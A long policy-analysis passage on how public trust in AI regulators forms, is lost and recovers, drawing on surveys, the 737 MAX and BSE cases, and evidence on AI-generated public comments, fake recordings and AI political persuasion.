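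Party labels may also be a poor guide to how people would feel about a specialist regulator, so asking about government itself is more useful. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Distrust fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. AP-NORC (2026) found that trust in federal information also rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats over those two years. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so many people were probably judging the president rather than any agency's work on AI. If an American AI regulator looked like part of the current administration, about half the country could change its mind about the regulator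 after an election.

People don't trust the companies much either. About six in ten adults in the Pew survey were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among people under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. In a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, at least 65% distrusted each of nine leading figures in the industry, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). Anthropic talks a great deal about safety, but about 75% distrusted its head, Dario Amodei, compared with 70% for OpenAI's Sam Altman.

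Scientists and experts usually do better, though the results depend on the other options in the poll. In the CNBC poll, 40% wanted the federal government to make the rules, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% wanted no regulation. When the Future of Life Institute's survey asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, people put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of AI companies. But a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, described in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, listed no expert body among its results. The technology industry came top with 28%, just ahead of state governments on 26% and Congress on 24%. Some of those voters may have picked the industry because they thought it at least understood AI.

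The broadest survey, which covers 47 countries, questioned more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70% thought AI regulation was necessary and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. The full report, published with the accounting firm KPMG (2025), adds that 83% didn't know of any law or policy on AI in their own country. Many who called the laws inadequate were therefore presumably expressing general unease.

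In the same survey, 76% wanted international law to govern AI, and 71% wanted governments, regulators and industry to share responsibility for governing it. A dedicated, independent AI regulator had the least support of the five options, at 64%. People could agree with as many options as they liked, so the figures show what they would accept but give little indication of which option they would prefer. People had the most confidence in universities and health organisations and much less in governments, but that question was about developing and using AI for the public good, not regulating it.

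The survey also allows a rough test of *Regulation and Distrust*. Support for AI regulation was highest in Finland, at 86%, even though Finns are among the most trusting people in the world and a simple reading of the model predicts that they would feel little need for rules. The model does better with trust in companies. Support was lowest in India, at 48%, where over 90% of people had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies. In richer countries, people had less confidence in those companies (64%, against 84% in emerging economies) and were less likely to think existing safeguards were enough. Support for regulation seems to depend more on whether people trust the companies that might do the harm than on whether they trust their neighbours.

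International rules also raise the problem of whether people trust foreign governments. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports a survey of 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries between February and May. In the median country, 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35% trusted the United States and 34% trusted the EU. The EU came first a year earlier, but that survey covered a different set of 25 countries, so the two results don't show whether opinion changed. The answers also depended heavily on how people felt about the country in general, and probably little on its AI laws. In Peru, 57% of people who liked China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those who didn't.

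### Two reasons to welcome AI

Trust in institutions may also affect how people feel about AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers to the World Values Survey from 40,960 people in 24 countries, mostly collected in 2024 and 2025. Respondents were asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 who chose one or the other, 57% said it was good.

Flanders and Nungsari describe two ways trust could lead to that answer. On the "stewardship pathway", people welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it responsibly. On the "substitution pathway", they welcome it because they distrust the humans who do the job now. Someone who thinks local officials take bribes, for instance, might prefer to have software decide who gets a building permit. An earlier study by Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar found something like this in content moderation, where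 people who distrusted other humans could be more willing to trust an AI system.

If people support AI mostly because they trust its regulators, a scandal at a regulator should make them more cautious about AI. But if they mostly see AI as an escape from bad institutions, the same scandal could make them more willing to let AI make decisions, just when nobody competent is checking those decisions.

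The survey contains hints of both substitution and stewardship. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into eleven groups by their values, leaving out their views on AI. The group most favourable to AI, at 62%, had relatively little confidence in institutions, as the substitution pathway would predict. A group that trusted institutions and joined many civic organisations was less favourable, at 56%. But within the most favourable group, people with more confidence in institutions were more likely to think AI was good, which fits stewardship better.

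These data cannot identify either pathway. The survey had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace a particular institution, and each person answered only once, so it can't show whether losing faith in a government changes anyone's view of AI. Group membership explained less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. Whether people thought science and technology made the world better was a much stronger predictor. To tell the pathways apart, researchers could randomly show some people a true report of corruption in a government office, then ask everyone whether they would like AI to take over some of that office's decisions.

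### Whether overseers should want more trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that institutions should aim to be trustworthy rather than to increase trust. She thinks they should give people usable evidence of their honesty, competence and reliability, so that people can decide when to trust them and when to refuse. Trusting people who don't deserve it is foolish and sometimes ruinous, as it was for the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Governments, however, often treat low trust itself as a problem to solve, and the EU's AI Act lists trust in AI among its aims.

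The political scientists Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti (2026) take a similar view of AI. Flanders and Nungsari summarise them as arguing for "calibrated trust", which depends on accountability and on how trustworthy an institution has shown itself to be, rather than for simply maximising trust. Suppose one evaluator's verdicts are right 95% of the time and another's 60%, while the public thinks both are right 80% of the time. A campaign that raised public confidence in both evaluators to 90% would reduce the public's error about the good one from 15 points to 5, but increase its error about the bad one from 20 points to 30.

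A government can do more for calibrated trust by giving its critics access to evidence than by asking everyone to become an expert. People rarely judge institutions alone. They rely on journalists, courts, opposition politicians and professional bodies to complain when something goes wrong. Most people will never read an evaluator's report, and 83% of those in the 47-country survey couldn't name a law on AI. In an emergency, a government also needs people to act on its warning before they have studied its record.

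*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes building distrust into oversight because people often supervise AI systems badly. Some accept whatever the software recommends, and others reject good advice because it came from a machine. Yet people trust an AI system more at first if they hear that a human is supervising it. If that human only rubber-stamps its decisions, the supervision reassures the public without making the system safer.

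Laux takes a solution from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democratic governments partly because democracies don't rely on trust. They hold elections, divide power and let courts overrule ministers, all on the assumption that some officials will be incompetent or dishonest. Laux draws six principles from this tradition. They concern the people who supervise AI systems, especially in public bodies, but a national AI regulator could apply them in roughly these ways:

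- Justification: the regulator gives reasons when it clears or blocks a model.
- Periodical mandates: its leaders serve fixed terms and have to earn renewal.
- Collective decisions: no official can clear a model alone.
- Limited competence: the regulator has only certain powers, so that it doesn't, for example, write the rules and also hear the appeals.
- Justiciability and accountability: people can challenge its decisions in court, and officials answer for their mistakes.
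- Transparency: outsiders can see what it found and how.

Australia's government fell short on justification and transparency when it withheld the findings of its Medicare review.

There is less evidence that such safeguards make people trust an institution. Sztompka's argument is mainly theoretical, and Americans already have most of these protections but don't trust their government much on AI. O'Neill warned in her lectures that constant audits and targets can make professionals worse at their jobs, because they start working for the auditor instead of the patient or pupil. An AI regulator's few skilled staff could similarly waste their time on paperwork that proves the regulator followed procedure.

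The safeguards also take time, which is a serious problem when an AI agent can break into a government server within an hour. One compromise would let a single official restrict a model immediately. To limit how long the public has to trust that official, the restriction would lapse after two weeks unless a panel confirmed it and published its reasons.

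## How institutions lose public trust and regain it

Even a regulator with good safeguards will sometimes make a serious mistake, and if people stop believing the regulator, its next warning will do little good. AI regulators are too new to have lost the public's trust and won it back, so the best evidence on how this happens comes from nuclear power, aviation and food.

### Why bad news counts for more

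Slovic, an American psychologist, argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He called this the asymmetry principle. He and his colleagues gave 103 university students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their homes. Some items were good news, such as a year without reported safety problems, and others were bad, such as the discovery that managers had covered up a problem. The students rated how strongly each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and they gave bad news the highest rating far more often than good news.

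Only one good item had a strong effect on many students. In it, a board of local citizens and environmentalists got the legal power to shut the plant down if they thought it was unsafe. This suggests that an institution may regain more trust by giving outsiders power over it than by advertising its record, although the students were only imagining how they would react.

Slovic thought bad news affects trust more than good news does, partly because bad news is usually about a definite event, while safety mostly means that nothing happens. People also tend to believe sources of bad news more than sources of good news. Once they distrust an institution, they avoid contact with it that might change their minds.

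It can also be reasonable for trust to fall faster than it recovers. In an invented example, a well-run plant has a 95% chance of a year without reported problems, and a badly run one has an 85% chance. The chance that a cover-up comes to light in a given year is 1% at the well-run plant and 10% at the badly run one. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% becomes 53% confident that the plant is well run after a quiet year, but only 9% confident after a cover-up. It would then take 21 quiet years to bring them back to 50%.

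*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food. But many British people already disliked GM food, so the bad news also confirmed what they believed. The asymmetry was much weaker among people who favoured GM food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which covers the nuclear and food industries, also found that people's initial trust affected how they took the news. A mistake may therefore do less harm to a regulator that people already trust than to one they distrust. This is a problem for AI oversight in the United States, where most people already doubt that the government can regulate AI.

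### When trust and controversy affect each other

These experiments measured people's first reactions to news, but a scandal can also lead to further scandals. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, modelled how public trust in government AI systems and controversy about them might affect each other over time. Their first equation gives each person's trust in the next period:

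T(t+1) = A W T(t) + (I − A) T(1) + B S(t)

- T(t) lists everyone's trust at time t, on a scale from 0 to 2, and T(1) is the trust they started with.
- W records how much each person listens to each of the others.
- A is how easily each person is swayed. I is the identity matrix, so I − A is how strongly each person is drawn back to their initial trust.
- S(t) is how intense each person thinks the controversy is, and B is how strongly they react to it. B is negative, because controversy lowers trust.

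The second equation gives the controversy in the next period, adding up the effects of every earlier period i from 0 to t:

S(t+1) = μ + Σ γ^(t−i) [α T(i) + β S(i)]

Here μ is the controversy that would arise anyway, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much of the past people remember from one period to the next. β is how much old controversy stirs up new controversy, and α is the effect of trust on controversy.

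To find out whether trust recovers from a shock, Lai and colleagues combine the two equations into one matrix, with the blocks AW and B in its top row and αI and (γ+β)I in its bottom row. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink each period. The shock dies out if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude.

With only one person, the condition is simple. Let a be the weight on past trust and b the effect of controversy on trust, which is negative. Controversy persists from one period to the next at the rate γ+β. The two eigenvalues, λ, are the solutions of

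(a − λ)(γ + β − λ) = αb

and their product is a(γ+β) + |b|α. If a and γ+β are both below 1, a shock dies out exactly when this product is also below 1.

Suppose a is 0.6, γ+β is 0.7, b is −0.3 and α is 0.4. Then a(γ+β) + |b|α is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, which is below 1, so trust recovers. A scandal that raises controversy by 1 lowers trust by 0.39 after two periods, and trust is nearly back to normal after six.

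If |b|α is 0.70 instead, the product is 1.12 and the swings grow. With b at −0.7 and α at 1, trust is 0.91 below normal two periods after the same scandal, 1.10 above normal after five and 1.32 below normal after nine. Real trust can't keep swinging more widely forever, so this result means only that, in the model, trust does not settle down again.

In Lai and colleagues' simulations, |b|α was never higher than 0.025, far too low to produce growing swings. Trust failed to recover because γ+β rose to about 1 and controversy kept itself going. If the model is right, settling old disputes quickly would help trust recover more than persuading people to react less strongly to each dispute.

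Initial trust does not appear in the stability condition. A publicity campaign that raised it would raise the level at which trust settles, but would not help trust recover from a scandal. A highly trusted institution can therefore be less able to recover from a scandal than a distrusted one. Splitting people into two echo chambers widened the gap in trust between the groups but, in the cases tested, hardly changed whether trust recovered. Lai and colleagues warn that recovery doesn't prove an institution deserves trust, since people may have stopped complaining without getting any redress.

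The model has serious limits. Nobody has fitted it to data, and it leaves out Slovic's asymmetry, because a fall in controversy raises trust as much as an equal rise lowers it. Lai and colleagues also assume that α is positive, so higher trust produces more controversy. They defend this as an effect of attention, since people may react more strongly when a system they expected to work well fails, but they call it a modelling choice and don't claim to have shown it.

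That choice matters because, in the model, controversy falls when trust falls, which helps trust recover. But a distrusted agency could easily attract more critics and more complaints. If α were −0.4 in the first example, with everything else unchanged, trust would settle about 0.43 below its old level. If α were any more negative, trust would keep falling.

### When an institution loses the ability to judge

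People may also keep trusting an institution that has become bad at its job. Nguyen (2026), an economist in Toulouse, treats the capacity to judge knowledge, or "epistemic capital", as something that wears out in *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era*. Epistemic capital includes peer review, shared benchmarks and tools for detecting AI-written text, and lets people tell original research from material that only recombines earlier work.

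In the model, skilled evaluators renew this capacity, but less effectively when they learn from poor material. The capacity also declines each year by 3%, plus 5% times the share of knowledge that is derivative. The loss is 3.75% a year at the starting share of 15%, and would be 5.5% at a share of 50%. If nobody pays for public evaluation, the lost capacity is not replaced.

With Nguyen's baseline numbers, too little capacity remains after about 15 years for any screening programme to work. After 24 years, original knowledge begins to shrink. By then, evaluators mistake so much derivative work for original work that official measures show original knowledge growing by 2.7% a year while it is shrinking by about 1%. Nguyen concludes that governments should fund evaluators first, then screening, and only then subsidise research.

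The dates are much less certain than the mechanism. Without the extra wear from derivative material, the nine-year gap between the two points almost disappears. Nguyen based the 3% figure on microbiology journals, whose editors contacted 4.8 reviewers per manuscript in 2016 and 6.8 in 2022, but the increase may reflect busier reviewers rather than less able ones. The model also implies that derivative work takes nearly 15 years to detect, while journals retract computer-generated papers after a median of about 550 days. Nguyen attributes this difference to journals catching only the most blatant cases.

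Nguyen's model is about research, not public trust in regulators. By analogy, an AI regulator that stopped hiring people who could check developers' claims might keep its reputation for years and then lose it in a single scandal.

### Aviation after the 737 MAX

Something like this happened to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

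The FAA had certified the aircraft, but it had long relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification work. Its office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, while roughly 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. In both cases the overseer could no longer check what it was approving, though here the cause was delegation rather than a flood of derivative text.

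After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU did so on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March. The public learned of the estimate only in December, at a congressional hearing.

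Other regulators also began to rely less on the FAA. They had usually accepted its judgement of American aircraft with few checks of their own. The FAA cleared the redesigned MAX on 18 November 2020, but European regulators, who had run their own test flights, did not clear it until ten weeks later. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in December 2020, more than half of Americans who heard about the aircraft's history said they would be unlikely to fly on it. About 45% said they would still be unlikely to after it had been back in service for six months. These answers are about the aircraft, which people may distrust without blaming the regulator.

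Congress passed the main reform that same month. It gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who work on the agency's behalf, required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS, and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day and soon limited Boeing's production. This was much faster than its earlier response, although visible damage to a fuselage is also easier to act on than a suspected software problem.

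Later that month, 71% of Americans told AP-NORC that air travel was safe. That share fell to 64% in February 2025, after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Confidence in federal agencies to keep flying safe also fell, from about six in ten to just over half. Both polls came after the 2020 reform, and neither has a comparable figure from before the MAX crashes, so they can't show whether trust in the FAA ever recovered, let alone whether the reform helped.

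### Food after BSE

Scientists in Britain identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in 1986. Ministers assured the public for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new, fatal brain disease in ten people.

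Britain then tightened its rules on cattle feed and kept older cattle out of the food supply. In April 2000 it moved responsibility for food safety from the agriculture ministry, which also looked after farmers' interests, to a new Food Standards Agency. The EU set up its own food safety authority in 2002.

In the new British agency's first survey, 52% of consumers were not confident in current food safety measures, according to the trade news site Just Food. The agency said this might reflect two decades of food crises. Just Food's *UK consumer concern over food safety declines* reported that concern then fell, and Atkinson's *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* (2010) reported that confidence rose fairly steadily through the decade.

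| UK consumers | 2000 | 2002 | March 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about BSE | 61% | 45% | 16% |
| Concerned about GM food | 43% | 36% | 19% |
| Confident in food safety measures | under 50% | no figure | 59% |

The 2010 figures come from a different survey, so the exact size of the changes is uncertain. But concern about BSE fell so much that a change of method is unlikely to explain it.

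The agency opened before this improvement, but it wasn't the only cause. BSE cases in British cattle fell from about 37,000 in 1992 to 1,400 in 2000 and 11 in 2010, mainly because of feed controls that the government had introduced before the agency existed, so people had much less to worry about. Confidence may also have started to recover earlier, but a health minister told Parliament in July 2002 that the agriculture ministry had done no similar surveys before 2000, according to Hansard (2002), the official record.

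Trust in the agency is even harder to track. The minister said that about 80% of consumers who had heard of the agency trusted it. In March 2010 the figure was 50%, up from 44% three months earlier. These figures may not reflect a real collapse and partial recovery. Atkinson warns against comparing the two surveys directly and thinks question wording, question order and the answer scale probably explain the rise. The Food Standards Agency started a new series in 2020, which can't be compared with the old ones either.

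People can regain confidence in regulators and still reject the product, as happened with GM food. British supermarkets began selling labelled GM tomato paste in 1996, and it sold well at first. American GM soya reached Europe later that year, a few months after the announcement about BSE, and opposition grew. In June 1999 several EU governments said they would block new GM approvals, and they did so until 2004, when strict rules on labelling and tracing GM food took effect.

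The rules on GM food did not win public support for it. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* reports that support had generally fallen since 1996, with some ups and downs, and that only 27% of EU citizens with an opinion supported GM food. Yet according to the report, the crisis of confidence in regulation that followed BSE was no longer the main influence on opinion. People objected that GM food seemed unsafe, unnatural and of little benefit to them. More people favoured apples modified with genes from crab apples (55%) than apples modified with genes from other species (33%), although the same regulators would presumably oversee both.

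BSE can't fully explain the opposition to GM food, because Americans also came to doubt the food without a BSE crisis of their own. An IPS Journal opinion piece that draws lessons for AI from GM food says the share of Americans who thought GM food was safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020. The real fall was probably smaller, since the later poll let people say they didn't know enough to judge.

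By analogy, a good AI regulator could win people's confidence without making them like AI. Someone who opposes a data centre because it will raise electricity prices has no reason to change their mind when the regulator gets better at testing models.

Britain's reform took food safety away from a ministry that had reason to protect farmers. In the United States, Congress had already removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, but the FAA still depended on Boeing for expertise. An AI regulator with the same formal independence could also depend on the companies it oversees, because frontier developers employ most of the people who understand their models.

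Australia can still collect the figures that Britain and the United States lack, because it has not yet created its AI regulator. It could survey the public before the regulator opens and repeat the same questions every year. If it also asked about an established regulator, such as the one for medicines, it could distinguish a change in trust in the AI regulator from a change in trust in government as a whole.

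## How AI changes the information that overseers receive

Even a trusted regulator can make bad decisions if its information is false. Officials get information from constituents' letters, comments on proposed rules, testimony, recordings, the news, and their own staff's analysis. Until recently, all of these took effort to produce, and officials could treat that effort as a sign that someone was serious. People can now use AI to produce convincing text, audio and video with almost no effort or money. Most of the evidence on how this affects officials comes from policy areas other than AI, such as gun control and clean air.

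### Letters to legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would treat AI-written letters like letters from people. Their Brookings article, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, describes the experiment. Students wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote more in the same style. Kreps and Kriner then emailed 32,398 letters to about 7,200 legislators and compared the reply rates for human-written and AI-written letters.

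Legislators answered AI-written emails only about 2 percentage points less often than human-written ones. The gap was about 4 points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, and close to zero on guns and health. Some legislators noticed mistakes, such as a writer with a woman's name who claimed to be a single father. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so the gap would probably be smaller today. But the experiment is poor evidence that AI-written emails change votes, because an office may answer an email it has barely read.

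Officials could misjudge how much people care about an issue even if every letter they received came from a real person who agreed with it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) points out that checking identities doesn't solve this problem, because fluent writing and a large number of letters no longer indicate how much people care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a district care a lot about a bill and 99,000 care a little. If a letter takes an hour to write, perhaps 10% of those who care a lot will write one and nobody else will, so their legislator gets 100 letters. If AI cuts the time to a minute, perhaps half of those who care a lot will write, along with 5% of the rest. Although nobody's opinion has changed, the legislator now gets 5,450 letters, 91% of them from people who care only a little.

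Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators can use polls and town meetings instead, but few local officials can afford a poll for every decision.

### Comments on proposed rules

American federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million, and the New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, and a single student who opposed the repeal produced about 7.7 million, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

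Neither side needed a language model to produce its fake comments. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, so analysts could easily see that something was wrong. A campaign today could use a language model to word each comment differently. The commission repealed the rules, but the fake comments probably didn't decide the matter, because it had proposed the repeal before any comments arrived.

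*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) found that the number of public comments on proposed federal rules began to grow long before AI could have contributed. The main federal website published about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few controversial proposals that attract organised campaigns account for much of the total. The law requires agencies to consider the arguments in comments, but not to weigh how many they receive.

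Even the official comment count on Regulations.gov was unreliable, for reasons unrelated to AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the website added that number to its total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test in which one count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants that had actually received about 164,000.

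The best-known recent case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas heaters to encourage people to buy electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Most items on the board's agenda attract no more than five comments.

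The evidence that AI-written comments defeated the rule is weaker than many people who now cite this case suggest. After the story appeared, CiviClick's chief executive told the newspaper that the campaign had not used AI to write the letters. The agency contacted roughly 175 of the supposed senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, and only five replied. Three of them said they had known nothing about the emails. If those five were a random sample, the true share of supposed senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who are surprised to hear they wrote to a regulator have more reason to reply.

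The board faced other pressures. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a federal prosecutor had warned that he would challenge such rules in court, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. But the vote was close enough that the rules would have passed if two members had voted the other way. The agency still doesn't know how much of the opposition was real, which is a problem whether or not AI wrote any of it.

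Ten residents of the San Francisco Bay Area similarly said they had not sent the emails opposing clean air rules that carried their names. The Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion piece that calls for prosecutors to act, says the campaign used another platform that advertises AI. In this case too, the forged identities are better documented than the use of AI.

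A California bill, SB 1159, would let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI, but an agency would first have to identify them. Kreps and Kriner wrote in 2023 that detectors could be close to 90% accurate. Suppose that AI wrote 2,000 of 20,000 comments and that a detector correctly classifies 90% of each kind. It would catch 1,800 of the AI-written comments but also flag 1,800 that people wrote, so half the comments the agency ignored would be genuine. Newer detectors make fewer mistakes, but they can't distinguish a forged comment from a genuine one that its sender edited with a chatbot.

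Agencies that write rules on AI may find it especially hard to tell which public comments are useful. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on federal AI proposals, set aside 10,452 comments shorter than two pages because they were unlikely to contain much substance. Individuals wrote about 80% of them. Length was a quick, rough way to find the comments with technical content, but anyone can now ask a chatbot to turn a paragraph into ten pages with citations. Some people will use this to explain a good point they couldn't have put into words, so officials will have to read a long comment in full to find out whether it makes one.

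### Testimony and recordings

Guardian Australia found that Australia's parliamentary committees were also receiving AI-assisted submissions that cited non-existent studies, according to *Il Parlamento australiano è invaso da studi inventati dall'IA* (2026), a report by the Italian news agency AGI. In some submissions most of the references were invented, and some of this material reached the committees' own reports. One submission, to an inquiry into family violence and suicide, credited the psychologist Divna Haslam with a paper that did not exist and misrepresented her team's findings. The organisation that wrote it said it had found the errors but then uploaded the wrong version.

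Courts have also received fake recordings. In September 2025 a California judge threw out a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted an AI-generated video of a witness.

As people learn how convincing fakes have become, a guilty person can also more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018. In September 2025 Donald Trump said that a video of someone throwing objects out of a White House window was probably made with AI, although his press office had already treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

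In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians could regain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, and some then read a response in which the politician either stressed how hard it was to know what was true or accused opponents of spreading lies. Both responses won back some support, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and they didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

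The video result may be out of date, because the experiments took place before people could make a realistic clip by typing a sentence. The result for text may matter more for AI oversight. Much of the evidence about AI systems is text, such as logs, chat transcripts and leaked emails, so a developer that denied an incident would be disputing the kind of evidence that people doubt most readily. This inference applies a result about politicians to companies. Investigators with access to a developer's computers can also check logs against each other, which a newspaper reader cannot do.

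### News

American newspapers already publish a good deal of AI-written text. In *AI Use in American Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven, and Rarely Disclosed*, Jenna Russell and colleagues ran a detector on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. They estimated that AI had written at least part of about 9% of the articles. When they checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand, only five disclosed the use of AI. An AI-written article can be accurate, so these figures don't measure how much of the news is wrong.

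Errors are easier to measure when people get their news from chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the November midterms. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

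Voters are overseers too, and those who go to the wrong polling place may lose the chance to vote. The test doesn't show how many people followed a wrong answer, or how often a search engine or a neighbour would have misled them instead.

### Staff analysis

Officials see most evidence only after their staff have sorted and summarised it, and AI now does some of this work. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each comment on a proposed rule supports or opposes it. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their tone. American law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, which is harder to do if nobody can explain how the software reached its conclusions.

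Well-designed tools could help officials handle large numbers of comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise and flag near-duplicates from a single source. Staff could then count form letters as a sign of public concern without mistaking them for thousands of separate pieces of technical evidence. They could also record how they answered each objection. The proposal's success would depend on whether the software could identify an important comment that was unlike the others.

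AI has also put false information into analysis that governments paid for. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government on welfare penalties, after an academic noticed that the report contained invented references. The firm had used a language model to help prepare it.

Expert reviewers use AI as well. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a study of AI-written text in government documents, cites an estimate that language models wrote or substantially changed 6.5–16.9% of the text in reviews for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT appeared. AI regulators rely on the research that these reviewers approve. The estimate doesn't separate reviewers who used a model only to improve their prose, which does little harm, from reviewers who never read the paper.

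### Persuasion, offloading and feedback loops

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could weaken people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs. AI can persuade and manipulate people. It can lead to cognitive offloading, in which people hand their thinking to AI and may lose the skill. It can also create feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output and the range of ideas they draw on narrows.

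The best evidence is on AI's ability to persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. Models that the researchers had optimised for persuasion shifted people's agreement with a statement by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point.

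The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Nearly a third of the factual claims made by the most persuasive version were inaccurate. More than a third of a conversation's persuasive effect remained a month later.

Conversations with AI models changed voters' views of candidates less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, voters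 who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

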